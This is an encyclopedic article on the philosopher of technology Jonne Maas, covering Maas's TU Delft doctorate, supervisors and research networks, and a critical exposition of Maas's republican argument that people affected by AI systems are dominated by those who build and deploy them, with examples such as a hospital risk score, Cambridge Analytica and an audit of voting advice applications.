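# Jonne Maas, philosopher of technology: career and work on power and freedom in AI

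## Education, doctorate and research networks

Jonne Maas is a philosopher of technology who works on power and freedom in societies that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Maas uses political theory to examine how machines, and the people who build and own them, affect the way others live. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), Maas (2025) argues that people who depend on AI systems in health care, the courts and public administration are less free because they live under power they do not control, even if the systems never harm them.

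Maas earned a bachelor's degree in physical and social sciences, with a major in AI, from the University of Amsterdam, and then a master's degree in Philosophy of Science, Technology and Society from the University of Twente. *Jonne Maas MSc*, a TU Delft staff page from the doctoral years, dates Maas's interest in the ethics and politics of AI to this period of study.

At TU Delft, Maas joined the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology section of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. According to the staff page, Maas planned to use insights from political theory to improve "ethics-by-design" methods, which try to build moral values into a technology during its design. In the dissertation, Maas took the more radical position that work on the technology itself will not be enough and that the legal and economic order around it has to change too. Maas defended the dissertation on 8 January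 2025 in the Senate Hall of the university's conference centre, according to TU Delft's *Doctoral defence J.J.C. Maas*.

### Supervisors and examiners

Maas had two promotors (the Dutch term for professors who supervise a doctorate and approve the thesis), each from a different faculty. One, Jeroen van den Hoven, is professor of ethics and technology and edits the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. According to the World Health Organization's biography, *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he was the founding scientific director of the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, run jointly by the Dutch technical universities, and chaired the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation until 2016.

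Catholijn Jonker, professor of interactive intelligence, brought expertise in computer science. The podcast profile *Catholijn Jonker* lists value-sensitive AI, negotiation, teamwork and intelligent agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) among her subjects. One of her projects, the Pocket Negotiator, gives people AI support while they bargain. Maas says Jonker's suggestions at monthly meetings shaped much of the thinking in the dissertation.

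The co-supervisor (copromotor) was Juan Durán, an assistant professor in Maas's section according to TU Delft's *People* page. Maas says Durán's analytic approach made the work more precise.

Four independent members examined the thesis:

- Ibo van de Poel, of TU Delft, who has argued that new technologies are best understood as social experiments.
- Virginia Dignum, of Umeå University in Sweden, who had already worked with Maas on several projects.
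- Filippo Santoni de Sio, of Eindhoven University of Technology, who has written with Van den Hoven on keeping autonomous systems under meaningful human control.
- Uğur Aytaç, of Utrecht University, who has himself argued that social media dominate people in their role as citizens.

Sabine Roeser of TU Delft was the reserve member. At least one examiner, Aytaç, had published on the thesis's central concept. In the introduction, Maas defines the thesis's scope partly by contrast with Aytaç's work on citizens and the state, focusing instead on relations among citizens.

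### Research networks

Humane AI Net, a project under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, provided part of the funding and also paid for many of Maas's conferences and research visits. *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a network of universities, research centres and companies that connects AI laboratories with specialists in human-computer interaction and in the cognitive and social sciences. Its goal is trustworthy AI that can cope with complex social settings. Maas's joint projects with Dignum were also part of the network, and Maas thanks Dignum for carrying its fifth work package.

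Jonker introduced Maas to a second consortium, the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre, which runs from 2020 to 2029. Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* reported a government grant of €20 million over ten years. Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence with the aim, according to Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre*, of "expanding human intellect instead of replacing it". Maas took part as an affiliate, because the funding for the doctorate came from elsewhere, and attended the meetings that the logician Rineke Verbrugge organised for doctoral researchers.

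Maas also received feedback on drafts from colleagues at the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which Van den Hoven directs. According to TU Delft's *Delft Digital Ethics Centre*, the centre translates ethical values into design requirements that engineers, policy makers and regulators can use. Maas trained in a tradition with much the same aim, which helps explain why the dissertation uses the language of "designing" for freedom even where its proposals concern law and ownership.

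Maas also made two research visits to the Australian National University in Canberra. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who has written on the power of online platforms, sponsored them. The visits gave Maas the chance to talk with Philip Pettit, whose theory of freedom the dissertation adopts.

### Publications and position

The dissertation has six chapters, and journals had published the first three before the defence. The table gives the details from the dissertation, except for the date of *Machine Learning and Power Relations*. The article is in a 2023 issue of its journal, but TU Delft dates it to 2022.

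| Year | Title | Co-authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* | Herman Veluwenkamp (first author), Marianna Capasso, Lavinia Marin | *Philosophy & Technology* 35(3), article 71 |
| 2022 | *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics* | None | *Journal of Responsible Technology* 9, article 100022 |
| 2022 (issue of 2023) | *Machine Learning and Power Relations* | None | *AI & Society* 38(4), pages 1493–1500 |
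| 2025 | *Freedom in the Digital Age: Designing for Non-Domination* | None | Dissertation, TU Delft; Simon Stevin Series in the Ethics of Technology, volume 37 |

The other three chapters are *Opening the Black Box of AI, Only to Be Disappointed*, *Beyond Participatory AI* and *Making Sense of Digital Domination*. Besides the co-authors in the table, Maas thanks Van den Hoven and Aarón Moreno Inglés, a fellow doctoral candidate in Delft, for their part in the papers. TU Delft's repository also holds a study of voting advice applications, online tools that help people choose a party or candidate, listed under *J.J.C. Maas*.

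The last dated evidence of Maas's position is the doctoral defence in January 2025. The section's undated staff list at TU Delft still includes Maas among the PhD candidates, but that entry is out of date because Maas has since completed the doctorate.

### Republican freedom

The whole argument depends on one idea from political theory, usually introduced with the example of a slave who has a kind master. Suppose the master never gives an order the slave would mind, never punishes the slave, and lets the slave come and go. The question is whether the slave is free.

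Many people in liberal democracies hold that a person is free when nobody actually interferes with their choices. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative freedom; Maas calls it freedom as non-interference. Interference means that another agent takes options away or coerces someone with threats or penalties. Natural limits, such as being unable to jump ten metres into the air, do not count. Read strictly, this view implies that a slave whose master never interferes is free. Maas, drawing on the political theorists Christian List and Laura Valentini, considers this wrong, because nothing protects the slave if the master's mood changes.

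The other answer comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought with roots in ancient Athens and Rome, which Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived. It is unrelated to the US party. Republicans understand freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is free only when nobody holds uncontrolled power to interfere with them. Someone living under such power is dominated even if its holder never uses it. The slave with the kind master is therefore as much a slave as the one with the cruel master, although the second has a far worse life.

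The power in question is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people under it. A kind master may follow his slave's interests, perhaps better than the slave could, but his power is still arbitrary because he could stop at any moment without answering to anyone. Following Pettit, Maas adds that the people under a power must control it, directly or indirectly, since only they can say what their interests are. This requirement leads easily to democracy, which Maas thinks republicanism supports by its nature. The political theorist Frank Lovett, on whom Maas otherwise relies a good deal, disagrees that it does.

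Lovett's test for arbitrariness differs slightly from Pettit's. He asks whether effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain the power from outside. The two tests usually give the same result, but an office that strictly follows published rules could pass Lovett's and fail Pettit's if the people under those rules had no say in them. Maas uses both formulations, but the later proposals depend on the demand for control by the people affected, which comes from Pettit's.

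The two conceptions of freedom also disagree about interference without domination. A government that collects taxes under threat of a fine interferes with its citizens, and on the strict liberal view it takes some of their freedom each time. A republican looks first at who controls the government. If citizens can contest its decisions and a separation of powers holds it in check, it can interfere without dominating anyone. A benevolent dictator, by contrast, dominates people even if he leaves them in peace for decades.

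None of this requires people to depend on nobody, which would be an impossible standard. Nor do they have to exercise control all the time, as long as they are able to. Maas compares this to riding a horse. While the horse goes where the rider wants, the rider doesn't need to pull the reins, but the reins must work. A rider who has no way to steer lacks control, even if the horse happens to be heading the right way.

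Domination also comes in degrees. Maas takes three conditions from Lovett: one party depends on the other, the other has more power, and that power is to some extent arbitrary. The more a party would lose by leaving, the more dependent it is. In a patriarchal society, a wife may stay with a husband who decides whether she can see her friends, because life outside the marriage looks worse to her. Maas illustrates arbitrariness with a museum guard. A guard who throws out a visitor for touching a painting acts within known rules. A guard who does it for no reason acts outside them, but the visitor can complain and a manager can overrule the guard. If the manager does nothing, the guard's power is arbitrary.

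Maas follows Lovett in saying that domination is wrong even when nothing bad happens, because it hinders human flourishing for three reasons. A dominant party can extract services or goods from the other. The constant possibility of abuse makes it hard to plan a life. And the dominated person has a second-class standing, which can wear away self-respect. The first reason barely applies to the slave with the kind master, and the second applies less the more dependable the kindness is. The third applies in full, so the claim that harmless domination is still wrong depends heavily on standing. A reader who cares only about how people's lives actually go will find that claim less persuasive than Maas does.

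A liberal can also reply that the slave example attacks a caricature, and Maas does describe the target as an extreme interpretation of non-interference. A more careful liberal could count likely as well as actual interference, and a slave fares badly by that measure. Republicans answer that probability is the wrong thing to measure, because even if the master is so reliably kind that the risk is almost zero, the slave's freedom still depends on the master's good character. That seems a good answer for slavery. The slave example can't show whether it is equally good for less extreme relations, where leaving is hard but the powerful party is under some real constraint, because that depends on how much control the weaker party has.

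Maas also admits that the framework is limited by its Western and rather individualistic outlook. Maas uses it anyway because it ties what a person can do to the power that others hold over them.

The choice between the two conceptions determines what counts as a remedy, as Maas shows in a disagreement with Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff argues that companies such as Google take away people's freedom when they collect data about them and use it to steer their behaviour. Maas agrees that freedom is lost but thinks the loss happens earlier, as soon as a company has uncontrolled power over people, even if it has not yet used it. On Zuboff's account, a company could therefore give its users their freedom back by no longer steering them. Maas's view implies that those users would be treated better but would be free only once they had some way to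 hold the company to its new behaviour.

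## How AI systems give developers power over users

The republican objection applies only where one party holds power over another, so Maas has to show that the people behind an AI system hold power over the people it assesses. Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, tries to show this for machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples. Writers on AI ethics already discussed power often, but Maas complained that they rarely said what it was or what made it wrong.

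Maas argues that people who need something from an AI system depend on those who make and run it, which gives the makers power over them. That power becomes domination when nobody can properly hold the makers to account.

In the 2022 paper, "developers" are everyone who has input before the system goes into use, including managers, programmers, the people who set acceptable error rates and outside experts such as doctors. The "user" is the organisation that puts the system to work, such as a bank that screens loan applications, and the people the system assesses are the "end-users". In the dissertation, Maas uses clearer terms. Developers and deployers together are the "shapers", and end-users are part of the "affected", a group that also includes indirect end-users and society at large.

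### From dependence to power

Maas uses an account of power from Cristiano Castelfranchi, of the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome. In this account, an agent has the "power of" reaching a goal if it has the skill, resources and opportunity to achieve it alone. If X lacks one of these and Y has them all, X depends on Y to act, and Y has power over X with respect to that goal.

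Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, give a semi-formal version. Roughly:

> X depends on Y for task τ if X lacks the power to carry out τ and Y has it.

A task pairs a goal with the action that achieves it, and the relation holds for a particular context and time. Having the power means that success is highly probable but not guaranteed. The dependence is also "objective", meaning it exists even if neither party knows about it.

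Defined this way, power over others is very common. A baker has it over a hungry customer. But the customer can go to any of several bakers, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call OR-dependence. The baker also needs the customer's money, so each depends on the other for a different goal, which they call reciprocal dependence. Finding a power relation therefore doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong, and Maas doesn't claim that it does.

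Maas applies the idea to a bank's loan software. An applicant who wants a loan needs the bank's approval, and the bank relies on the software to decide. Since the software's output depends on how people designed and deployed it, the applicant depends on those people too. Banks also need borrowers, though Maas says little about that dependence. The dependence is still unequal, because a bank can usually do without one applicant more easily than the applicant can do without the loan.

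### An invented patient

In the dissertation, Maas names three choices that give developers this power: which definition of fairness to use, which error rates to accept, and whether to build or deploy the system at all. For example, suppose a hospital offers nurse visits to heart patients at high risk of an emergency. Software scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and those who score 70 or more get the visits, so a patient who scores 66 does not.

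1. The patient wants the visits but can't authorise them. The hospital can, so the patient depends on the hospital.
2. The hospital goes by the score, so the patient's care depends on the software's output and the threshold.
3. People chose the threshold and designed the software, so the patient depends on them as well.

The first issue is error rates, which depend on the threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will have an emergency. With the threshold at 70, the software selects 150 patients, including 80 of the 100. With the threshold at 60, it selects 260, including 92 of the 100. The lower threshold finds 12 more people in danger, but the hospital also has to visit 98 more people who would have been fine. Somebody has to decide whether that is worth it, since no medical fact settles the question. A patient with a score of 66, who would get a visit only under the lower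 threshold, has no part in that decision.

The definition of fairness could matter just as much. Suppose this patient lives in a poor district where medical records are sparse, so the software misses more emergencies there. If fairness means using the same threshold for everyone, the patient gets no visits. If it means missing the same share of emergencies in every district, the hospital might have to lower its threshold for this district to 62, and the patient would qualify. The hospital could also have let its doctors decide who gets visits, without a score.

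One objection is that so many people work on a system that no individual's influence amounts to power. Maas accepts that nobody can trace the power to one person. Programmers work in teams and often build on open-source code by people they have never met. Maas replies that the power belongs to the shapers taken together. This is convincing for a hospital or a company, which can make decisions and change them, but less so for scattered contributors who never decide anything jointly, even if the patient depends on all their work.

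### When power becomes domination

For the second step, Maas has to show that the shapers' power is unaccountable, and gives two technical reasons why it is. First, because a machine learning system learns from data, the link between its developers' actions and its behavior is weaker than in ordinary software. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, in which the system does harm and there is nobody others can reasonably hold responsible. Second, these systems are opaque, which makes it hard to find out what produced an output, whether the grounds for it were acceptable, and who decided on them.

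Maas uses postcodes as an example. If the bank turned down most earlier applicants from one postcode, the software learns to reject later applicants from there. If the bank then trains the software on the software's own decisions, the pattern reinforces itself. Maas thinks a republican could accept this kind of statistical judgement, provided the applicant had an effective way to hold someone to account. That is difficult when nobody can explain why the software rejected the application. Developers do catch some faults. Google found its software labelling people as gorillas, and Amazon abandoned a sexist recruitment tool. But because the software is opaque, developers can't be relied on to find such faults.

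Maas claims only a potential for domination, because domination comes in degrees. The heart patient is less dominated if another hospital nearby uses different software, or if the visits are convenient rather than necessary. If the hospital makes one person answerable for all the software's output, there is at least some legal accountability. Maas still considers the potential for domination a problem in itself, even when the software's results are correct.

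The two steps are in tension, because the first depends on design choices governing what the system does, while the second depends on learning having weakened that connection. If the connection broke completely, the shapers would have no more control over the patient's score than the patient has. In a footnote, Maas takes the middle position that the shapers exercise power only through the system, but that the power doesn't rest in the system alone.

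Separating the choices from the individual outputs mostly resolves the tension. Opacity may hide why this patient scored 66, but the hospital could still readily explain the threshold, the definition of fairness and the decision to buy the software. Opacity therefore accounts for less of the problem than the paper suggests, since the patient mainly lacks a way to make the hospital answer.

In the dissertation, Maas describes the 2022 paper's link between domination and AI as "relatively underdeveloped". In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2025), Maas attributes the lack of accountability to ineffective regulation, drops the earlier caution about potential, and concludes that all citizens of modern digital societies are dominated. The 2022 argument alone can't support this much broader claim.

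### Two remedies

To end domination, Maas proposes making those who shape an AI system accountable, both through institutions and within individual projects. Giving everyone equal power over the system would also end domination, but Maas rejects this as unrealistic because not everyone has the knowledge or the wish to develop software.

Ethical guidelines are the weakest institutional measure. Maas cites the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who criticised them as marketing with no significant influence on developers' decisions. Law is more promising, but the EU's AI Act was then only a proposal, and it was unclear what its audits would involve. Maas insists on outside checks because the shapers keep control when a company inspects itself. Legal liability would give end-users a means of enforcement. Maas doesn't think it is enough, because a fair arrangement has to provide both legal and moral accountability,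 and the law may not distinguish between the two.

For individual projects, Maas recommends design for values, especially value-sensitive and participatory design, in which stakeholders can challenge decisions from the planning stage. If explanations are hard to get afterwards, it makes sense to let people object beforehand, while the choices are still visible. For example, heart patients could argue about the threshold when the hospital sets it, and a more varied group of testers might find a fault before it hurts anyone.

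Developers would still be in charge under value-sensitive design, which critics have long found vague about which stakeholders to include. Maas therefore wants clear procedures for how developers choose stakeholders, how they weigh values and how far stakeholders can contest their decisions. The 2022 paper does not settle who would force developers to follow these procedures, a question Maas addresses later.

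### Unintended bias and low-paid workers

Many harmful biases come from old injustices recorded in the training data, and the developers may never notice them. It is odd to call such a bias an exercise of power, because Philip Pettit defined interference as a "more or less intentional" attempt to worsen someone's choices (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*).

Maas argues in a footnote to the dissertation that although some effects will be unintended, the shapers still choose deliberately whether the system should exist, so stakeholders should have a say in that choice. This makes the shapers answerable for taking a risk, but it doesn't make the bias itself an exercise of power. The argument holds without that claim, because the heart patient is under the hospital's power whether or not bias lowered the score.

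Data labellers, the often low-paid workers who mark up the examples from which a system learns, are a harder case. They plainly influence what the system does. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) urge researchers to look beyond bias to the labour conditions and historical inequities behind datasets. By Castelfranchi's definition alone, the heart patient also depends on the labellers, because the software needs their work.

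The conclusion of Maas's dissertation mentions the people who mine minerals for chips and the crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers often earn little and have hardly any bargaining power against the companies that use them. Maas writes that it would be "too permissive" to say that they dominate end-users, because they have no meaningful say in whether the system is developed or deployed.

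Excluding labellers is surely right, but the test excludes more people than Maas acknowledges. A junior programmer who enters the threshold on a manager's instructions also has no say in whether the system goes ahead, yet the 2022 paper counts programmers as developers. The test also fits badly with Maas's own list of choices, since someone who sets the error rate has power over the heart patient even if they couldn't stop the project. It would be better to ask who has discretion over a choice that matters to the people affected, whether or not that choice determines if the system goes ahead.

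### Rival accounts

Some republican philosophers think automation could make people freer. Hamilton discusses the case Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram made for this in 2022: algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will of their own, they leave officials less discretion, and they don't get tired, hungry or proud. But on Maas's account, the power belongs to the people behind the algorithm, so domination is possible even if the algorithm has no will. A fixed threshold also moves discretion from individual doctors to whoever sets the threshold.

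Sparks and Jayaram accept part of this. They say that when a bank uses an algorithm to grant loans, its officials must be "under the equal influence of citizens", who must be able to challenge the decisions. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often such conditions hold. But their comparison with human officials exposes a gap in the 2022 paper. Before the software, the heart patient depended on a doctor, whose reasons may have been just as obscure. To show that AI makes people *less* free, Maas would need to show that the new dependence is worse than the old one, perhaps because one decision now binds thousands of patients at once.

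Hamilton reaches a conclusion close to Maas's by examining social media and targeted advertising. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that advertisements will spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he already adapts his behaviour to a power he can't control. Hamilton emphasises political causes more than the 2022 paper does, arguing that technology companies escape accountability because they operate across borders and innovate faster than governments can regulate.

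Hans de Zwart stays closer to the technical explanation in *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*. He argues that when public bodies use systems that learn from examples, people can't know the reasons for decisions and so can't meaningfully contest them. He prefers systems with explicit rules, though he warns that these may also fall short of democratic legitimacy. A published points scheme would help the heart patient see why the hospital refused the visits, but it wouldn't by itself give patients any control over the points.

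*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes information even more central, treating power in AI as control over who collects information, who interprets it and whom it makes visible. Maas's chain leaves this out, and it matters because people who don't know that a system has scored them can hardly object. But this view seems too narrow as a full account of power, since a heart patient who knew everything about the software would still have a score of 66 and no way to authorise the visits.

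*Automatic Authorities* (2024) agrees with Maas that some people use AI to exercise power over others, but it also takes seriously the possibility that generative AI systems will exercise power themselves as they come to mediate people's access to information. On Maas's account, that power would come from the companies that make and run the systems. This view is easy to defend when a system applies a threshold that somebody chose, but harder when it behaves in ways that no one at the company chose or foresaw.

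## Why fair and explainable AI is not enough

Suppose the hospital's software treated every district fairly and could fully explain each score. The heart patient would understand the score of 66 better, and might get the nurse visits, but would still have no control over the people who designed the software and chose the threshold. Maas thinks AI ethicists have neglected this lack of control because they mostly understand freedom as non-interference and so focus on harmful results.

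Maas directs this criticism mainly at what the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls the first wave of AI ethics, which tries to improve existing systems. Second-wave writers ask whether a system should exist at all and who should govern it. Maas sides with them but thinks they have mostly studied the gap between marginalised groups and everyone else. The dissertation deals with the gap between the people who shape a system and everyone it affects, including those who have so far benefited from it.

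### Choosing a conception of freedom

Conceptual engineering is the part of philosophy that tries to improve the concepts people use. Its practitioners distinguish a concept from its conceptions, which are more precise ways of spelling it out. John Rawls's "justice as fairness", for example, is one conception of justice. A conception can be clear and still do moral damage. Maas gives the example of the older understanding of rape, which excluded rape within marriage. Once a wider understanding replaced it, married women had a name for the wrong and could bring charges against their husbands.

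Maas, Herman Veluwenkamp, Marianna Capasso and Lavinia Marin applied this method to digital technology in their 2022 paper, to which Maas contributed the discussion of freedom. They first decide what purpose a concept should serve in a particular setting, then look for the conception that serves it best. For large technology companies, they want the concept of freedom to identify a desirable relation to the powerful.

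They argue that strict non-interference does this badly. Targeted political advertising removes none of a voter's options, so on the strict view it takes away no freedom, yet many people feel that it does. The paper also cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of the big platforms to a loaded gun on a table, which is unsafe to leave there even if nobody has picked it up to shoot. Whether or not Twitter's ban on Donald Trump was just, who gets silenced depends on who runs the company.

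Freedom as non-domination fits this worry well. Republican political theorists had applied it mainly to the relation between a state and its citizens, so the paper only had to extend it to companies and their users.

Critics of conceptual engineering complain that it changes the subject. Someone who asks whether advertisements leave people free may feel that talk of checks on corporate power doesn't answer the question. The paper replies that two conceptions concern the same topic if they are similar enough for the purpose at hand. But then the result depends heavily on who picks the purpose. If the purpose of the concept of freedom is to identify good relations with the powerful, a theory about such relations will almost certainly be preferred. A liberal could say that its purpose is to protect people's actual choices, and could count deception as a kind of interference. The paper accepts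 that the choice between conceptions is a matter for moral debate, so the method clarifies the disagreement without settling it.

For the same reason, Maas disagrees with Shoshana Zuboff about when people lose their freedom. Zuboff sees the loss as a later effect of Google's uncontrolled power, while Maas sees being subject to that power as itself a loss of freedom.

Maas also thinks Zuboff's ideas point towards republicanism. Zuboff defends a "right to the future tense", the ability to project yourself into the future and make it a meaningful part of your present. A wife who needs her husband's permission to see her friends can't do that, even in a month when he always says yes. This is a good reply as long as people know about the power they live under. An early Google user who didn't know what the company could do with search data could still plan ahead, and for that user the loss Zuboff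 describes may have begun with the steering.

### Mill's harm principle

In *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics*, Maas traces the field's interest in harmful outputs to John Stuart Mill. According to Mill's harm principle, people may do as they like unless they harm someone else, where harm means injuring another person's rightful interests. Maas treats the principle as an application of freedom as non-interference.

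The evidence comes from ethics guidelines. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI list the prevention of harm as one of four basic principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found that transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy came up most often. Maas reads all five as ways of preventing or reducing harm. Some writers worry about autonomy, but they usually focus on how it is affected once a system has steered someone or made a decision for them. Maas recognises a few exceptions, such as the European Group on Ethics, which treats self-determination as a human right.

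As a result, Maas argues, developers treat symptoms. They might write a program that detects bias in training data, while the same people keep deciding which systems to build and how they should behave.

The guidelines' focus on harm is weak evidence that the idea came from Mill. Doctors recognised a duty to avoid harm long before him. In *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* (2024), Stockinger, Maas and colleagues liken the Commission's four principles to those of bioethics.

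Mill is also a difficult opponent for Maas, because he rejected slavery on the ground that it puts one person under another's control. Maas replies that Mill was still worried about the harm a master might do, whereas a republican objects to the slave's inferior standing. But the political theorist Nadia Urbinati has argued that the harm principle covers arbitrary power. Maas concedes that the chapter doesn't engage with this debate, and says that in the dissertation "harm" means interference that has bad mental or physical consequences.

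That makes the argument clearer but limits its target to a narrow reading of Mill. If Urbinati is right, AI ethicists could take power seriously without giving up the harm principle, and Maas's complaint would be about how they apply it. The practical criticism would still hold, because a developer who checks only a system's outputs will overlook who controls it.

### Cambridge Analytica

Maas tests the argument on the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which became public in 2018. The company had used data from millions of Facebook users, without their knowledge, to profile voters. In the 2016 US presidential campaign, it identified undecided voters and showed them advertisements that favoured the Republicans. Critics mostly objected to the invasion of privacy and the damage to democracy. Maas agrees, but thinks the users were also wronged because they had no way to hold anyone to account.

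Maas gives three reasons for this. Facebook's users had no good alternative, since a social network is of little use until other people join it. They didn't know about the profiling, so they couldn't object. And automated targeting hid the campaign from public view by reaching each person privately. Before the internet, a party might have canvassed one neighbourhood more heavily than another, but residents could protest against a poster or ask the canvasser to leave.

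In Maas's view, the users affected by the Cambridge Analytica scandal were dominated mainly by Facebook, because they depended on its service. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt after the scandal, which Maas counts as a kind of accountability, but Facebook suffered nothing comparable.

One objection is that no hard evidence shows the advertisements changed anybody's vote. Maas answers that a person who shoots at someone and misses has still done wrong, and that the company should never have been able to try. This is a good answer to people who judge actions only by their results, but a liberal can also condemn both the shooting and the attempt to manipulate voters as attempted interference. The case would be a better test if Facebook had collected the data and never let anyone use it. A republican would still object, while someone concerned only with interference would have much less to complain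 about.

Another objection is that nobody has to use Facebook. Maas compares its users to women in a society that leaves sexual abuse unpunished. These women can avoid danger by staying at home, but they should not have to stay at home out of fear. Likewise, people should be able to decline Facebook because they don't care for it, rather than to protect themselves.

In the dissertation's conclusion, Maas returns to the case and asks who was affected, assuming for the sake of argument that the advertisements worked. Voters whom the company profiled and swayed were more affected than people whose data it took but never used to nudge them. Americans without a Facebook account still had to live under the president others had elected. Someone on a farm in New Zealand would notice only when that president did something with global effects. Maas concludes that people are affected to different degrees,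 and suggests that the degree indicates how severe the domination is.

This doesn't fit the rest of the theory very well, because it ranks people partly by what happened to them. Two Facebook users with similar accounts were equally exposed to Facebook's power, even if Cambridge Analytica targeted only one of them. If domination depends on dependence and uncontrolled power, as Maas says elsewhere, both were dominated to the same degree. It is easier to defend distinguishing either user from a New Zealand farmer who has no account, since the farmer doesn't depend on Facebook.

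### Political naivete

Maas wrote the dissertation's fourth chapter, *Opening the Black Box of AI, Only to Be Disappointed*, with Jeroen van den Hoven. Its title alludes to an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who complained that sociologists described how technologies came about but neglected the moral and political side. Maas and Van den Hoven similarly argue that AI ethics often examines a system apart from the society that uses it.

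They call this political naivete. In its simple form, developers meet an ethical standard but achieve little because they have overlooked the wider situation, just as an airline won't become sustainable by asking passengers to bring their own coffee mugs. A content-moderation system that breaks up echo chambers is of little use in a country where state censorship keeps citizens in one anyway. Designing a system democratically means little if a dictator then uses it.

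In its complex form, developers understand the value they are trying to serve too narrowly. They might adopt one statistical definition of fairness without considering others, or carefully consult people about their preferences without noticing that social media has already shaped those preferences. This is also a problem for Maas, because giving people a say in AI development helps less if the companies have influenced what those people want.

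One of the chapter's examples is a 2019 satire in which Keyes and colleagues imagine an algorithm that selects lonely elderly people to be processed into food. They then revise it to meet the standards of fairness, accountability and transparency. To make it accountable, they give each person ten seconds to object.

Some broader evidence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who examined 526 papers presented at two leading AI ethics conferences between 2018 and 2021. They found that the research remained rather abstract and paid too little attention to social context, although it was improving towards the end of the period. The newest of these papers are now five years old, so the study can't show how well the criticism fits the field today.

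Technical work on fairness and explanation is still useful. An explanation could help the heart patient prove that the hospital had used the wrong blood test, even if the threshold stayed at 70. Maas and Van den Hoven accept that the narrow and broad approaches can go together, and say they want to supplement work on explainable AI rather than replace it.

### Deontic provenance

They also criticise researchers for asking what a system does but rarely how it came to have authority. Suppose two sheets of paper list the same train times, but British Rail issued only one of them. A traveller has a reason to rely on that sheet that doesn't depend on the times printed on it. The example builds on the work of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that things such as banknotes have their powers because people accept them as having a certain status. That status brings rights and duties, which Searle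 calls deontic powers.

Maas and Van den Hoven therefore want AI systems to have a "deontic provenance", a traceable record of who made and authorised them. A doctor has some reason to act on accurate software, but also needs to know whether anyone with the proper authority has approved it for use on patients. The chain of approval has to end in a real source of authority. The chapter borrows a comparison with debt, in which nobody can be rich just because they have endless debtors who each borrow from the next, since someone in the chain has to have actual money.

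In the dissertation's introduction, Maas uses Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, as an example of unsupported authority. The site displayed security seals that it had made itself. No institution guaranteed them, and they gave users no legal backing when their data leaked.

The EU's AI Act could supply part of the missing record. It requires developers to keep extensive documentation, which would connect a system to the Act and through it to the EU. But critics say that industry had too much influence on the Act, and that it lets developers decide which risks are acceptable. A system could therefore have a complete record that leads back to a flawed source. Maas and Van den Hoven don't specify what would make a source good enough, but they say it need not be a law. Informal representatives whom the public comes to accept, such as Martin Luther King or Greta Thunberg, can also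 be a source.

For the heart patient, the record would show who chose the threshold of 70 and who approved it. The patient could then complain to the right person much more easily, but that person wouldn't have to listen. Maas therefore treats provenance as necessary for non-domination, but looks to other institutions for the control that records don't provide.

### An audit of voting advice applications

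Maas has also worked with the kind of guidelines that the dissertation criticises. Elisabeth Stockinger, Maas, Christofer Talvitie and Virginia Dignum assessed seven voting advice applications, which compare a user's answers to political questions with the positions of parties or candidates. Building these tools involves judgement, such as choosing a formula for the distance between voter and party. Stockinger and colleagues cite research showing that recommendations can differ by up to 90% depending on the formula.

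The team used the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. They turned these into 50 criteria suited to voting advice and checked them against publicly available information. Maas analysed the Dutch application StemWijzer and wrote the parts on human agency and accountability.

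For each requirement, an application's score is the average share of the available points that it earned on the criteria:

> score = (1 / number of criteria) × sum of (points earned / points available)

Privacy, for example, has three criteria. A hypothetical application with full marks on one, half marks on another and none on the third would score (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

| Application | Developer | Main results |
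|---|---|---|
| StemWijzer | Dutch non-profit | Comparatively high on diversity and robustness |
| Wahl-O-Mat | German federal agency | Full marks on privacy; comparatively high on diversity, robustness and transparency |
| Smartvote | Swiss non-profit | Relatively high on transparency; no points on human agency |
| Kieskompas What2Vote | Dutch research company | Weak across the requirements |
| Aftonbladets valkompass | Swedish newspaper | Low on privacy; more attention to user documentation than What2Vote |
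| HS Vaalikone | Finnish newspaper | Low on privacy; information scattered across articles and code |
| SVT Nyheters valkompass | Swedish broadcaster | Average across the requirements |

No application scored well overall, and all scored badly on accountability and societal well-being. None had a published assessment of its effects on human rights or a published definition of fairness. Privacy scores varied the most, perhaps because a publicly funded agency can collect very little data, while a private company has to earn money. The low scores partly reflect the method, since developers may have done work they never published. The scoring also involved the team's judgement, and seven applications may not represent all of Europe.

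Stockinger and colleagues recommend four improvements:

- Developers should state prominently that the advice is subjective, and show results from more than one method.
- They should involve a wider range of people in the design, including minorities.
- They should explain their methods in a form that ordinary users can find and understand.
- They should disclose the values and assumptions behind the tool, including its idea of democracy.

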